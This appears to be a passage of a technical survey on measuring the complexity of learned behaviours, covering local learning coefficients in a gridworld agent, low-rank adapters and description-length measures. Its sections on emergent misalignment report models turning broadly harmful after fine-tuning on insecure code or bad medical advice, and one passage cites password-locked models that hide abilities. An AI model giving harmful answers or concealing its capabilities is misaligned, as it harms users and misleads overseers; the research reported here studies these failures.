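Elliott and colleagues tested the theory on the mouse in the 11 × 11 grid. The mouse's network has 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole grid. It has about 197,000 weights, calculated from the layer sizes they list. They trained it with REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes each action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. A full run had about 8,100 gradient steps, each using 9,600 episodes.

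They varied the mixing parameter α, the share of episodes with randomly placed cheese, from 0.4 to 0.7, and the discount γ from 0.97 to 0.99. Cheese that takes T steps to reach is worth γ^(T−1), so a detour reduces the reward more when γ is lower. For each of the twelve combinations, they trained 14 or 15 networks from different random seeds. To identify a network's stage, they compared its action probabilities in all 14,520 states with the pattern that defines each stage.

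With α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, they trained 25 networks and estimated the LLC at six points in each stage.

| What the mouse does | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Moves up or left with equal probability | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| Goes to the corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| Goes straight to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

A regular model with this many weights would have an LLC of nearly 100,000. The LLC rose sharply at each transition while the regret fell sharply, a pattern that Elliott and colleagues call "opposing staircases". All three stages appeared in 23 of the 25 runs, but Elliott and colleagues had picked these values of α and γ because the values most often produced both transitions. With α at 0.6 or 0.7 and γ at 0.99, the mouse never went through the corner-seeking stage. The theory allows this, because a cheese-seeker can overtake the first policy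 before a corner-seeker does.

They also ruled out two simpler explanations for the staircase. The overall size of the weights grew steadily from about 70 to 77. The LLC isn't just regret on another scale either, because it rose by a different amount per unit of regret removed in each of the two transitions (p ≈ 0.0001).

The difference in mean LLC between the corner-seeker and the cheese-seeker is 202.5. If the corner-seeker's regret were 0.05 higher (an invented figure), n\*/log n\* would be 4,050, using natural logarithms, and n\* would be about 43,000 episodes.

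The actual gap is larger. An ideal corner-seeker misses the cheese in 71% of random placements, and averaging over all states with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98 gives a gap of about 0.37. This lowers n\* to about 4,600 episodes, less than half the number used in one gradient step. But in the run that Elliott and colleagues show in detail, the mouse was still seeking the corner after 2,000 steps, or about 19 million episodes.

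The formula therefore can't predict how long a real agent will stay in a stage. One reason is that regret has no natural unit. If the cheese were worth 10 instead of 1, the regret gap would be ten times as large and n\* would fall, although the LLCs would stay the same. The theory has a constant β that sets how strongly regret counts, and these calculations set it to 1. Elliott and colleagues make only the qualitative predictions that training should move between plateaus and that the LLC should rise when the regret drops.

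### Sampling near the trained weights

Nobody can measure the volume directly in a space with 197,000 dimensions. The estimator instead measures how much the regret rises when the weights wander around their trained values:

1. Start at the trained weights w\*.
2. Take a small step that combines a move towards lower regret, a pull back towards w\* and random noise.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and discard the early samples.
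4. Average the regret of the remaining samples, subtract the regret at w\* and multiply by nβ, which also sets how strongly the sampler avoids high regret.

If one weight adds w² to the regret, where w is its distance from the trained value, the samples spread out until that weight adds 1/(2nβ) on average. The weight therefore contributes 1/2 to the estimate, so a regular model with d weights gets d/2. A weight that adds w⁴ contributes 1/4, and a weight with no effect on the regret contributes nothing.

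The pull towards w\* keeps the samples local, but it also biases the estimate. Elliott and colleagues set nβ to 1,000 and the strength of the pull to 200. With these settings, a weight that adds 0.1 · w² contributes 0.25 and one that adds 0.01 · w² contributes less than 0.05. The exact value is 0.5 for both, so the estimate partly ignores weights with only a slight effect. For small transformers, *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) uses an nβ of 30 and a pull of 0.01, which would count much slighter effects almost in full. LLC estimates from studies with such different settings aren't comparable.

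Poor settings can also make the estimate meaningless. If the pull is weak and nβ is high, the sampler may find better policies than the one at w\*, which in effect trains the network and makes the estimate too low. If the pull is weak and nβ is low, the sampler drifts to weights that perform no better than a generic policy. Regret can't rise much further there, so the samples contain little information about w\*. If the pull is strong and nβ is low, the regret barely changes and noise dominates. Elliott and colleagues ran five chains of 6,000 steps for each estimate, which took about five hours of GPU time per checkpoint, even for this small network.

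*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) tested several samplers on deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices and have known local learning coefficients. Every sampler was accurate on average at some step size, but the standard one, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), often diverged at the step sizes where its average error was near zero. Two versions that adapt the step size to each weight were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and ranked networks by their coefficients more reliably, in models with up to about 100 million parameters. No existing theorem guarantees that any of these samplers converges on such networks. When the true value is unknown, SGLD can return a plausible but wrong estimate with no obvious warning.

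Elliott and colleagues used one of the adaptive samplers. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that this sampler overestimates the LLC at less degenerate minima, where fewer changes to the weights leave the loss unchanged. This bias could exaggerate the difference between a simple policy and a complex one, though probably not enough to explain a tenfold rise from the first stage to the last.

Lau and colleagues recommend comparing networks that differ in only one respect. They did this with an image classifier and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each lowered the LLC and raised accuracy on new images. The training loss was close to zero in most of these runs, so it couldn't have shown these differences.

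### Same policy, different coefficient

In every gridworld run, the LLC gradually fell during the second half of the cheese-seeking stage, although the policy hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues attribute this to the network learning simpler representations of the same policy. The LLC's sensitivity to representation is useful for studying a network's mechanism, but it means the LLC isn't a property of the policy alone. One could define a policy's complexity as the lowest LLC of any weights that produce it. Even with a perfect sampler, an estimate from one trained network would then be at most an upper bound.

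The LLC also depends on the reward used to calculate the regret. It counts nearby weights that perform equally well, even if they make the agent take a different route. The corner-seeker's value of 126.2 therefore describes how precisely the weights must be set to match its performance when the reward is for reaching the cheese. It doesn't measure the complexity of the goal of reaching the corner. If the reward were for reaching the corner, the same weights could have a different LLC.

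Elliott and colleagues also estimated the LLC using only states with the cheese in the corner, where the corner-seeker and the cheese-seeker both have zero regret. The transition between the two policies often still appeared as a spike or a change in slope, but the estimates varied much more within and between runs. The evidence is therefore weakest in the states that matter most to the claim that agents learn one goal over the other because it is simpler, since regret does not distinguish the two goals there.

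A low LLC doesn't imply a short program either. Lau and colleagues describe a model with a single weight w between 0 and 1:

f(x, w) = w⁸ · f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) · f₂(x)

Here f₁ returns its input, while f₂ is a random lookup table. Near w = 0, w⁸ is so small that the model stays close to the table over a wide range of weights, which gives the table an LLC of 1/16. The function f₁ is much simpler but has a higher LLC of 1/2. Lau and colleagues call the example contrived, because a real network's weights act more like source code than like a dial between two fixed functions. They think the LLC might depend less on the model for neural networks, but they haven't shown this. Until someone does, explaining a network's preference for simple functions by its preference for a low LLC risks being circular.

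### From the ideal learner to a trained agent

The theorem is about a Bayesian learner, whereas real training follows gradients from one set of weights to the next. Elliott and colleagues say that how the two are related is an open problem. They use the Bayesian learner to make predictions and then test them on real networks, as *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) does for supervised learning. The opposing staircases are a successful prediction, but not a very demanding one, because any theory in which agents learn easy behaviour before hard behaviour would predict something similar.

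The timing of the transitions is a harder test, and here the results are mixed. Elliott and colleagues fitted a formula for the number of gradient steps before the mouse stops moving up or left at random and starts heading for the corner:

steps ≈ −180 + 688α + 15.1 / (1 − γ)

Raising γ from 0.97 to 0.99 delays the transition by about 1,000 steps. This fits the theory, because detours lose less reward at a higher γ, which reduces the regret gap between the two policies. Raising α from 0.4 to 0.6 also delays the transition, by about 140 steps in Elliott and colleagues' fitted formula, but the theory predicts the opposite. When the cheese is above and to the left of the mouse, a corner-seeker always reaches it and a random mover often misses it, so the more random placements at a higher α should widen the gap and bring the transition forward. Elliott and colleagues also say that a higher α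 increases the incentive to leave the first stage. One possible reason for the delay is that fewer episodes then reward going to the corner, which would slow gradient training but doesn't appear in the free-energy formula.

The theorem also assumes that no episode can earn more than the best expected return from its starting state. This holds in the gridworld, where moves have no random effects, but not in a card game, where a lucky hand can exceed the best expected return. For minima that aren't optimal, such as a corner-seeking policy, the theorem needs a further condition on the variance of the regret estimates, which has to be checked in each case. Elliott and colleagues point out that their estimator targets a version of the formula that uses the exact regret and doesn't need this condition.

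The paper studies agents in only one small grid without inner walls. It cites similar staircases in small autoencoders and transformers, but those networks learned from fixed data, not from rewards. It suggests using mazes next, training agents on some levels and estimating the LLC on others, to test whether the LLC can detect changes in how an agent behaves in situations it never encountered in training.

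## How few parameters a fine-tuned behaviour needs

Developers usually give a language model a behaviour by fine-tuning a pretrained model rather than training one from random weights. The pretrained model has already learned from a large body of text, and fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller set of examples or tasks. One can then measure the behaviour's complexity by how much of the model has to change to produce it.

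### Training in a random subspace

Li and colleagues proposed a measure called intrinsic dimension in 2018, and Aghajanyan and colleagues applied it to the fine-tuning of language models in 2020. Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, write the construction as

θ = θ₀ + P(θ_d)

Here θ₀ is the list of all D pretrained weights, and θ_d is a much shorter list of d numbers. P is a fixed random projection that turns those d numbers into a change to all D weights. Training adjusts only θ_d. Researchers repeat the training with different values of d, and the intrinsic dimension is the smallest d at which the model reaches a chosen threshold, usually 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning.

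Suppose a model has only three weights, so each setting is a point in ordinary space. If the good settings form a flat surface, a random line through the starting point will almost always cross it, and the intrinsic dimension is 1. If they form a line, training needs a random plane to reach them, and the intrinsic dimension is 2. If there is only one good setting, training needs all three dimensions. Like the local learning coefficient, intrinsic dimension is low when many weight settings perform well.

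Training in a random subspace works poorly for large models, so researchers now usually restrict the change in a more structured way.

### Rank, parameters and bits

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has m rows and n columns, B is m × r and A is r × n, where r is the adapter rank. With a rank of 1, the update detects one pattern in the layer's input and adds one pattern to its output, in proportion to how strongly the input matches. A higher rank allows more such pairs.

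At rank r, LoRA trains r · (m + n) parameters for each m × n matrix. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, rank-1 LoRA trains 8,192 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. A model has hundreds of these matrices, so even rank-1 LoRA trains about 3 million parameters in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, according to *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026).

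Other adapters train far fewer parameters at the same rank. LoRA-XS finds the r strongest input and output directions of W, freezes them, and trains only an r × r matrix that recombines them. Morris and colleagues' method, TinyLoRA, replaces that matrix with a weighted sum of fixed random matrices and trains only the coefficients of the sum. Many layers can share the same coefficients, so the whole update can have as few as one trained parameter.

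| Update to one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | Rank | Trained parameters | Bits, at 16 per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | up to 4,096 | 16,777,216 | 268 million |
| LoRA | 8 | 65,536 | 1.05 million |
| LoRA | 1 | 8,192 | 131,072 |
| LoRA-XS | 8 | 64 | 1,024 |
| TinyLoRA | 2 | 1 | 16 |

The rank-8 LoRA-XS update has a higher rank than the rank-1 LoRA update but needs less than 1% as many parameters. The number of parameters isn't a description length, because a single parameter with enough digits could encode a whole book.

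### Reasoning gains from 13 parameters

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, on 7,500 maths word problems from the GSM8K dataset. They used a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to each problem and rewards the correct ones. With 13 trained parameters, or 208 bits, accuracy rose from 76% to 91%. With 120, it reached 95%.

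Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce written solutions word by word, gained much less from updates of the same size. It reached 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, and worked best with at least a million.

Some of the 15-point gain may come from the test set-up. In a second experiment with a different training recipe, the same model reportedly scored 88.2% on GSM8K before any training, and training 13 parameters raised this to only 91.8%. The gains on harder problems are better evidence. Average accuracy on six maths tests was 40.3% without training, 50.1% with 13 parameters, 53.2% with 196 and 55.2% with full fine-tuning. Thirteen parameters gave about two thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning, although the scores for the untrained and fully fine-tuned models come from another group's study.

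Model size and family also matter. In a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, 16 parameters gave only 29% of the full improvement. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining.

They suggest that the model already contains the knowledge needed to solve the problems, and that training only has to change the style of its answers, for example by making them longer. Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) propose much the same explanation in *Tina*, where they used LoRA and reinforcement learning to raise a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on a set of 30 competition problems from 23% to 43% for about $9. Both explanations are still hypotheses.

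Morris and colleagues also hypothesise that reinforcement learning needs fewer parameters than supervised fine-tuning because it gives the model less to learn. Supervised fine-tuning makes the model learn every detail of a written solution, including the many that don't affect whether the answer is correct, such as its wording. In reinforcement learning, the only new information is which answers earned a reward.

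A later result makes this less convincing. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a teacher model with an ordinary LoRA adapter, then distilled it into a student with only a TinyLoRA adapter. The student generated its own answers, and the teacher gave feedback on every token (a word or part of a word). On maths problems, this produced rewards 10% higher on average than direct reinforcement learning with the same adapter and number of steps. A detailed training signal therefore doesn't necessarily require a large update. Whether the student learns from its own answers or from someone else's text may matter more. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that supervised fine-tuning might behave differently if the examples came from the model itself.

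### The same task with different solutions

Prasad and colleagues kept the task fixed and varied the style of solution the model learned to write. They fine-tuned two Gemma models, with 1 and 4 billion parameters, on GSM8K using 14 styles, from bare answers to short programs. For each style, they trained 20 or 30 LoRA adapters of different sizes and recorded the smallest one that reached a target training accuracy. The target was the same for every style, and was 63% for the larger model.

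| Style of solution (4-billion-parameter model) | Parameters needed | Accuracy over six test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Program that a computer then runs | 1.5 million | 46% |
| Reasoning written freely by a larger model | 2.1 million | 42% |
| One or two sentences of reasoning | 3.9 million | 33% |
| The same, with four irrelevant steps added | 2,730 million | 21% |
| Answer only | 5,246 million | 7% |

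Styles that needed fewer parameters gave better results on new problems, with a rank correlation of 0.93 for the larger model and 0.75 for the smaller one. Solution length was a much weaker predictor (0.31 and 0.24). A longer output can be easier to learn if each step follows from the previous one in a way the model has already learned. But on a set of puzzles that included number sequences and counting rectangles, bare answers without reasoning needed the fewest parameters and gave the best results.

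The value for bare answers exceeds the number of parameters in the model, so it can't be the true number of dimensions needed. It can be this large because, at full rank, the two LoRA matrices together have about twice as many entries as the square matrix they modify. Prasad and colleagues point out that any adapter method gives only an upper bound on intrinsic dimension.

The sweep also could not have shown that as few as 13 parameters were enough, even if they were, because its smallest adapter applied rank-1 LoRA to two matrices in every attention layer, which takes far more than 13 parameters.

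### What a small update can guarantee

A small update can't memorise many training examples, so if it performs well on them, it has probably learned something that also works on new ones. Zhu and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ,

accuracy on new problems ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) · √[(C · ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m]

Here C is the compressed size of the update in bits, m is the number of training problems and n is the number of answers sampled for each. They sampled 64 answers for each of the 456,285 problems in their maths dataset. At 95% confidence, an update of 5,000 bits would lower the guaranteed accuracy by about 7 percentage points. An update of 5 million bits would lower it by more than 100 points, so the formula would give no guarantee.

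Zhu and colleagues made C small by rounding each TinyLoRA parameter to one of five values, so that each takes about 2.3 bits instead of 16. They tested a 4-billion-parameter model on maths, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The guaranteed accuracy was 9% to 51% above the untrained model's accuracy and within 6% to 11% of the student's measured accuracy. Ordinary rank-1 LoRA on the same model gave no useful guarantee at any precision.

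The formula counts only the bits in the update, because the pretrained model is fixed in advance. Its guarantee applies only to new problems drawn from the same distribution as the training problems, so it can't distinguish a mouse that seeks the corner from one that seeks cheese if the cheese was always in the corner during training.

### A narrow habit or a broad change of character

Rival generalisations also occur in language models. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary coding requests answered with insecure code, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, a result called emergent misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that a survey of experts before the result was published showed it was highly unexpected.

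The training data fit both a narrow habit, "write insecure code", and a broad disposition, "be harmful". In *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*, the same group measured whether a narrow or a broad solution is easier for a model to represent. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, the model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

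Teaching the model only the narrow habit was difficult. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't work, because the general misalignment disappeared only when bad advice made up so little of the data that the model hardly learned to give it. Adding a penalty for any change in the model's behaviour outside medicine did work. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

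They then compared the narrow and broad solutions in three ways:

- For efficiency, they scaled each update up and down and measured the loss on the medical training data at each size. The broad solution reached a lower loss, usually with a smaller update.
- For stability, they replaced part of each update x with noise y at right angles to it, using x′ = √(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y. As ε increased, the narrow solution got worse faster.
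- They also took the narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training. The model went back to being broadly misaligned.

The researchers repeated the comparison with a rank-1 adapter, a rank-32 adapter and a steering vector, which is a single list of numbers added to the model's internal activity. All three could represent either solution. The smallest sufficient rank is therefore 1 for both solutions, so rank can't explain why training tends to produce the broad one.

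The broad solution usually needed a smaller change in the weights than the narrow one, but it changed the model's answers about twice as much, even on medical questions.

These results fit the simplicity claim well, but they don't isolate simplicity as the cause. The broad solution also fits the training data better, so training could favour it even without a bias towards small updates. In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers suggested that this is because a narrow solution has to recognise medical questions and has a very high loss whenever it fails to. If it gives the expected word a probability of 0.9 in 95% of cases but only 0.001 in the other 5%, its average loss is 0.45, whereas a broad solution that always gives 0.7 has a loss of 0.36. A reader objected that models are good at recognising medical questions and could treat doubtful cases as medical.

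Another reader pointed out that GPT-4o had written the bad advice when given a short instruction to be subtly misaligned. That instruction might be easier for a model to learn than a rule that applies only to medicine. If so, the result depends partly on how the researchers produced the data.

### Less misalignment at higher ranks

If a broad disposition takes fewer parameters to learn than a narrow habit, a small adapter should favour the disposition, and a larger one should also have the capacity to learn the habit. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, observed this pattern in Qwen2.5-32B. They fine-tuned the model on 6,000 examples of insecure code with adapters of four ranks, then sampled 800 answers per rank to eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. Another language model judged the answers.

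| Adapter rank | Misaligned, share of coherent prose | Misaligned, share of all answers | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8% | 10.4% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 10.9% | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 6.6% | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 3.1% | 1.3% | 5.4% |

Models trained at higher ranks answer in code more often, and code can't count as misaligned prose, so the share of prose answers that are misaligned matters. As rank rises, misalignment falls both as a share of all answers and as a share of prose answers, while insecure code becomes more common, though unevenly.

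Drake and Eberstadt think a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to build a separate mechanism for insecure code, so it strengthens a "misaligned persona" the model already has. They represent the persona as a direction in the model's internal activity, the average difference in activity between misaligned and aligned answers. This direction was already detectable before the model had any instruction training. Adding it to a related model that had not learned from the insecure code made 2.8% of its answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions.

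However, the pattern doesn't hold in general. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the model showed little broad misalignment at any rank. Full fine-tuning of the 32-billion-parameter model produced almost no broad misalignment with insecure code but a rate of about 22% with bad medical advice, so extra capacity doesn't always lead to the narrow habit.

Another experiment by Drake and Eberstadt counts against explaining the preference for broad misalignment by the size of the update. If the model becomes broadly misaligned because that takes a smaller change in its weights, penalising large changes should make broad misalignment more common. They added such a penalty to full fine-tuning on insecure code. At the strongest setting, the insecure code disappeared, but broad misalignment reached only 1.1%. The experiment had a single run per setting and used code instead of medical advice,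 so it doesn't refute Turner and colleagues' result, but it suggests their explanation may not extend to other data.

### From a small update to a simple goal

All these numbers measure how large an update a behaviour needs in a particular pretrained model. If a network already contained both the first-bit policy and the random table over ten-bit states, with one weight that switches between them, fine-tuning could install the random table by changing only that weight. Parity might need a much larger update, even though its description is far shorter. A complex disposition that a model learned from human text may also need only a very small update to select.

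This is close to Carlsmith's picture of a goal that only has to point to a concept the model already has. The size of the update is therefore a reasonable measure for claims about what fine-tuning favours, but it can't show that the selected disposition is simple in itself or explain why pretraining made that disposition so easy to reach.

The measure can also change when the goal stays the same. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Capacity Allocation for Vision Language Action Fine-tuning*, report that a 7-billion-parameter language model nearly matches full fine-tuning at rank 4 to 8, while a 3.5-billion-parameter robot policy needs a rank of about 128. They also fully fine-tuned the robot policy on data from two arms and counted the directions needed to capture 99% of the change in each weight matrix. The arm missing from the pretraining data required more directions than the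 familiar one in every part of the network. Picking up a cup is the same goal with either arm, but the unfamiliar arm needs different movements. The two arms' datasets also differed in other ways, which may explain some of the gap.

Fine-tuning can produce an update of much higher rank than the behaviour needs. Drake and Eberstadt took the full update from fine-tuning on bad medical advice and kept only its strongest directions. Broad misalignment returned gradually as they kept more directions, up to 256. Yet Turner and colleagues, using a different model, produced broad misalignment by training a rank-1 adapter on bad medical advice.

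A small adapter, like a small student that fails to copy its teacher, may fail because training did not find the right values. Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates at each size and kept the best, since the right learning rate depends on the size of the update. They also found that TinyLoRA worked best when it kept only the two strongest directions of each weight matrix, and that its performance depended on which layers shared parameters. Using one learning rate throughout, or adapting different layers, could give a different threshold for the same behaviour.

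The 90% threshold causes another problem when the pretrained model is already good at the task. In Morris and colleagues' second experiment, full fine-tuning reached 91.7% on GSM8K, which puts the threshold at 82.5%. The model already scored 88.2% before fine-tuning, so the intrinsic dimension is zero. With the 76% baseline from their first experiment, the model would need some training to reach the same threshold. Defining the threshold as a share of the improvement avoids this problem but makes the result depend more on the baseline.

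Turner and colleagues' approach is more informative than a single threshold for comparing two rival goals, because it produces both solutions in the same model and compares their loss at every update size. Small differences would still be hard to detect. Carlsmith's 50 bits amount to about three 16-bit parameters, and in Morris and colleagues' experiments the 7-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower with 49 trained parameters than with 13.

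## How many examples or bits a fine-tuned behaviour needs

The weight changes from fine-tuning can take far more bits to store than the examples that produced them. If someone fine-tunes a model on ten examples, anyone with the same starting model, training code and random seed can repeat the training and get the same weights. Given those, the ten examples fully describe the update, so the number of examples needed to train a behaviour is another measure of its complexity.

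### Counting examples

The best-known count comes from LIMA, a 2023 project in which Zhou and colleagues used 1,000 examples to teach a pretrained language model to follow instructions well (recounted in Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*). Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training mostly teaches it which format to answer in. Critics replied that performance on many tasks levels off only after much more fine-tuning.

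Some later experiments needed far fewer examples. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) used models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, but a few hundred demonstrations were needed on MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

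Reinforcement learning can also work with very little data. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) studies training on a single example. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen maths problem also improved reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology. An artificial problem that combined several subjects worked even better.

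These results are good evidence that installing the behaviours in a pretrained model takes little data, but an example is a crude unit for measuring that data. An answer to a question with four options carries at most two bits if the options are equally likely, so 300 answers carry at most 600 bits. A single demonstration hundreds of words long may carry just as much. Counting examples also doesn't account for how much of each one the model could already predict. If a model would have written nearly the same solution itself, it learns very little from that solution.

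### Paying for surprise

Prequential coding gives a number of bits instead of a number of examples. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains it with two people, Alice and Bob. They have identical copies of a model, the same training code and the same questions, but only Alice has the answers.

1. The model gives a probability to each possible answer to the first question.
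2. Alice sends Bob the correct answer in a code based on those probabilities. If the model gave that answer a probability of p, this takes −log2(p) bits.
3. Alice and Bob both train their copies on the answer.
4. They repeat this for the next question, using the updated model.

At the end, Bob has the same trained model as Alice, although she never sent him any weights. The total number of bits she sent is the sum of −log2(p) over all the answers, where p is the probability the model gave each answer. A likely answer takes almost no bits, while an unlikely one takes many.

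Suppose a learner considers ten rules for the ten-bit states, from "copy bit 1" to "copy bit 10", and thinks them equally likely. The correct rule is "copy bit 1". The learner's probability for an action is the share of the remaining rules that predict it.

| State | Correct action | Rules left | Rules that predict the action | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1111100000 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 1.00 |
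| 1110000000 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 0.74 |
| 1100000000 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.58 |
| 1000000000 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.00 |

The four answers take 3.32 bits in total to encode, and all later answers take none. If the learner had seen the last state first, it would have needed only that one example, but the same number of bits. Only one rule in ten predicts action 1 there, so the answer would have taken log2(10) ≈ 3.32 bits and eliminated the other nine rules. Donoway and colleagues use a similar case to correct the common belief that a yes-or-no answer can teach a learner at most one bit.

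The number of bits depends on the learner. One that can only memorise states needs one bit for each new state, so it needs 1,024 bits for every policy, including the first-bit policy. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018), Blier and Ollivier used neural networks to compress the labels of MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, to 4,100 bits, about 2% of their uncompressed length. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) points out that such a total is an upper bound on the data's Kolmogorov complexity only if it includes the length of the learning algorithm.

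### Subtracting what stays unpredictable

Some surprise never goes away, because even a fully trained model can't predict which of several good wordings an answer will use. Donoway and colleagues subtract this part to get the excess description length (EDL):

EDL = prequential cost of n training answers − n · (average cost of a new answer after training)

In the example with ten rules, encoding new answers takes no bits after training, so the EDL is the full 3.32 bits. If the answers are pure noise, training doesn't reduce the number of bits needed to encode new ones, and the EDL is zero on average.

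A low EDL can also mean that the learner has barely started learning. Suppose the memorising learner gets 100 examples of the random-table policy, with randomly drawn states. About 95 of the states are different, so encoding the actions takes about 95 bits. But the learner still has to guess in 91% of new cases, so the EDL is only about 5 bits. After 10,000 examples, it has seen practically the whole table and the EDL is over 1,000 bits. The EDLs of two behaviours are therefore comparable only once the model has learned both equally well.

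Donoway and colleagues want to distinguish eliciting an ability a model already has from teaching it a new one. They report that in elicitation, the EDL per example falls steadily as the training set grows. In teaching, it can rise at first, because the model may need to see several pieces before it can use any of them. A model needed 10 to 100 times less information to learn a task that depended on multiplication when they taught it to multiply first.

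*Bits That Count*, which also uses EDL, finds that a few bits in a single example are often enough to unlock much of a model's best performance, if the model already had the ability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) finds something similar by counting parameters. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between the pretrained model and full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it.

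Formatting can distort these measurements. If every training answer begins with "The answer is", the model learns that phrase over the first few examples, and the measurement includes the bits needed to learn it, even though the phrase is unrelated to the ability in question. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

A prequential code encodes only the answers, not the weights, but Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that its length is related to the description length of the trained weights when a network fits its training data almost perfectly. They take the length of the prequential code and subtract the number of bits the final model needs to encode the training answers, whereas EDL subtracts the number it needs for new answers. On average, the result is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights,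 given the inputs and the training algorithm.

### Prompts, data and adapters on one scale

Vergara-Browne and colleagues define complexity for a task instead of a set of examples. A task consists of a distribution of inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. For a model with weights θ, the conditional complexity of task T at score δ is

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : program P, given θ, scores at least δ on T }

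This measure resembles Kolmogorov complexity, but it allows imperfect answers and doesn't count the bits in the model's weights. The information the model contains about a task is the task's complexity without the model minus its complexity with the model.

Nobody can compute the minimum, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues build programs and measure their length. Each program is a Python script plus any data it needs.

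| Type of program | What it stores | Where it does best |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A few examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task | Shortest programs |
| Data | Training examples, which the program uses to fine-tune the model before answering | Medium lengths |
| Adapter | The weights of a trained adapter | Longest programs |

The first two types use the model itself to compress the text. In the data programs, the model compresses each batch of examples just before training on that batch, as in prequential coding. These programs must also store the questions, whereas Bob already had them.

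The experiments covered many settings of each method and used three open models: SmolLM3 with 3 billion parameters, and Olmo3 with 7 billion and 32 billion. The programs that no other program beat on both length and score form a Pareto curve, which gives the best score found at each length.

On GSM8K, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. A program of about 151 kilobytes, or 1.2 million bits, raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. In translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. Following precise instructions, such as "do not use commas", took more bits, and all three models needed slightly over 10 million to reach their best score.

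Most of the 4,358 bits are code. The script takes 2,832 bits for the data method and 3,704 for prompts, which leaves roughly 650 to 1,500 bits for the examples. Much of the gain may come from learning what kind of answer the test expects, since the untrained model was scored with an empty prompt.

Fine-tuning data can take far fewer bits to store than the weight update it produces. Other researchers had compressed fine-tuning updates to about one bit per parameter and took this as a sign that fine-tuning adds little information. For SmolLM3, one bit per parameter is still 3 billion bits, while the entire maths training set compresses to about 30 million. Anyone can rebuild the update from the data, so 30 million bits is the better estimate of how much information fine-tuning added.

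Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models before and after post-training, the fine-tuning that developers do before release. Pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, and SmolLM3 needed about 50 billion. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly changed the score. SmolLM3's best score also rose, from 58.4% to 82.8%.

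The developers of both models included GSM8K training problems in post-training, which may explain part of this drop. In any case, whatever each model learned from its more than 100 gigabytes of post-training data is still in θ, so it isn't counted.

### What a program's length leaves out

All these lengths are upper bounds. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to beat their own curves with programs that stored a few examples and a few numbers to weight each example's effect on the model. The attempt failed, but they say they can't tell whether the curves are already close to the true minimum or this approach just didn't work.

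They also treat every Python library as part of the machine that runs the program, so library code doesn't count toward the program's length. This is reasonable for comparing practical methods, but someone could shorten any program to almost nothing by moving its contents into a library. They say they avoided this. As with Kolmogorov complexity, the choice of machine can change the measured length by more than the few hundred bits that separate two short programs.

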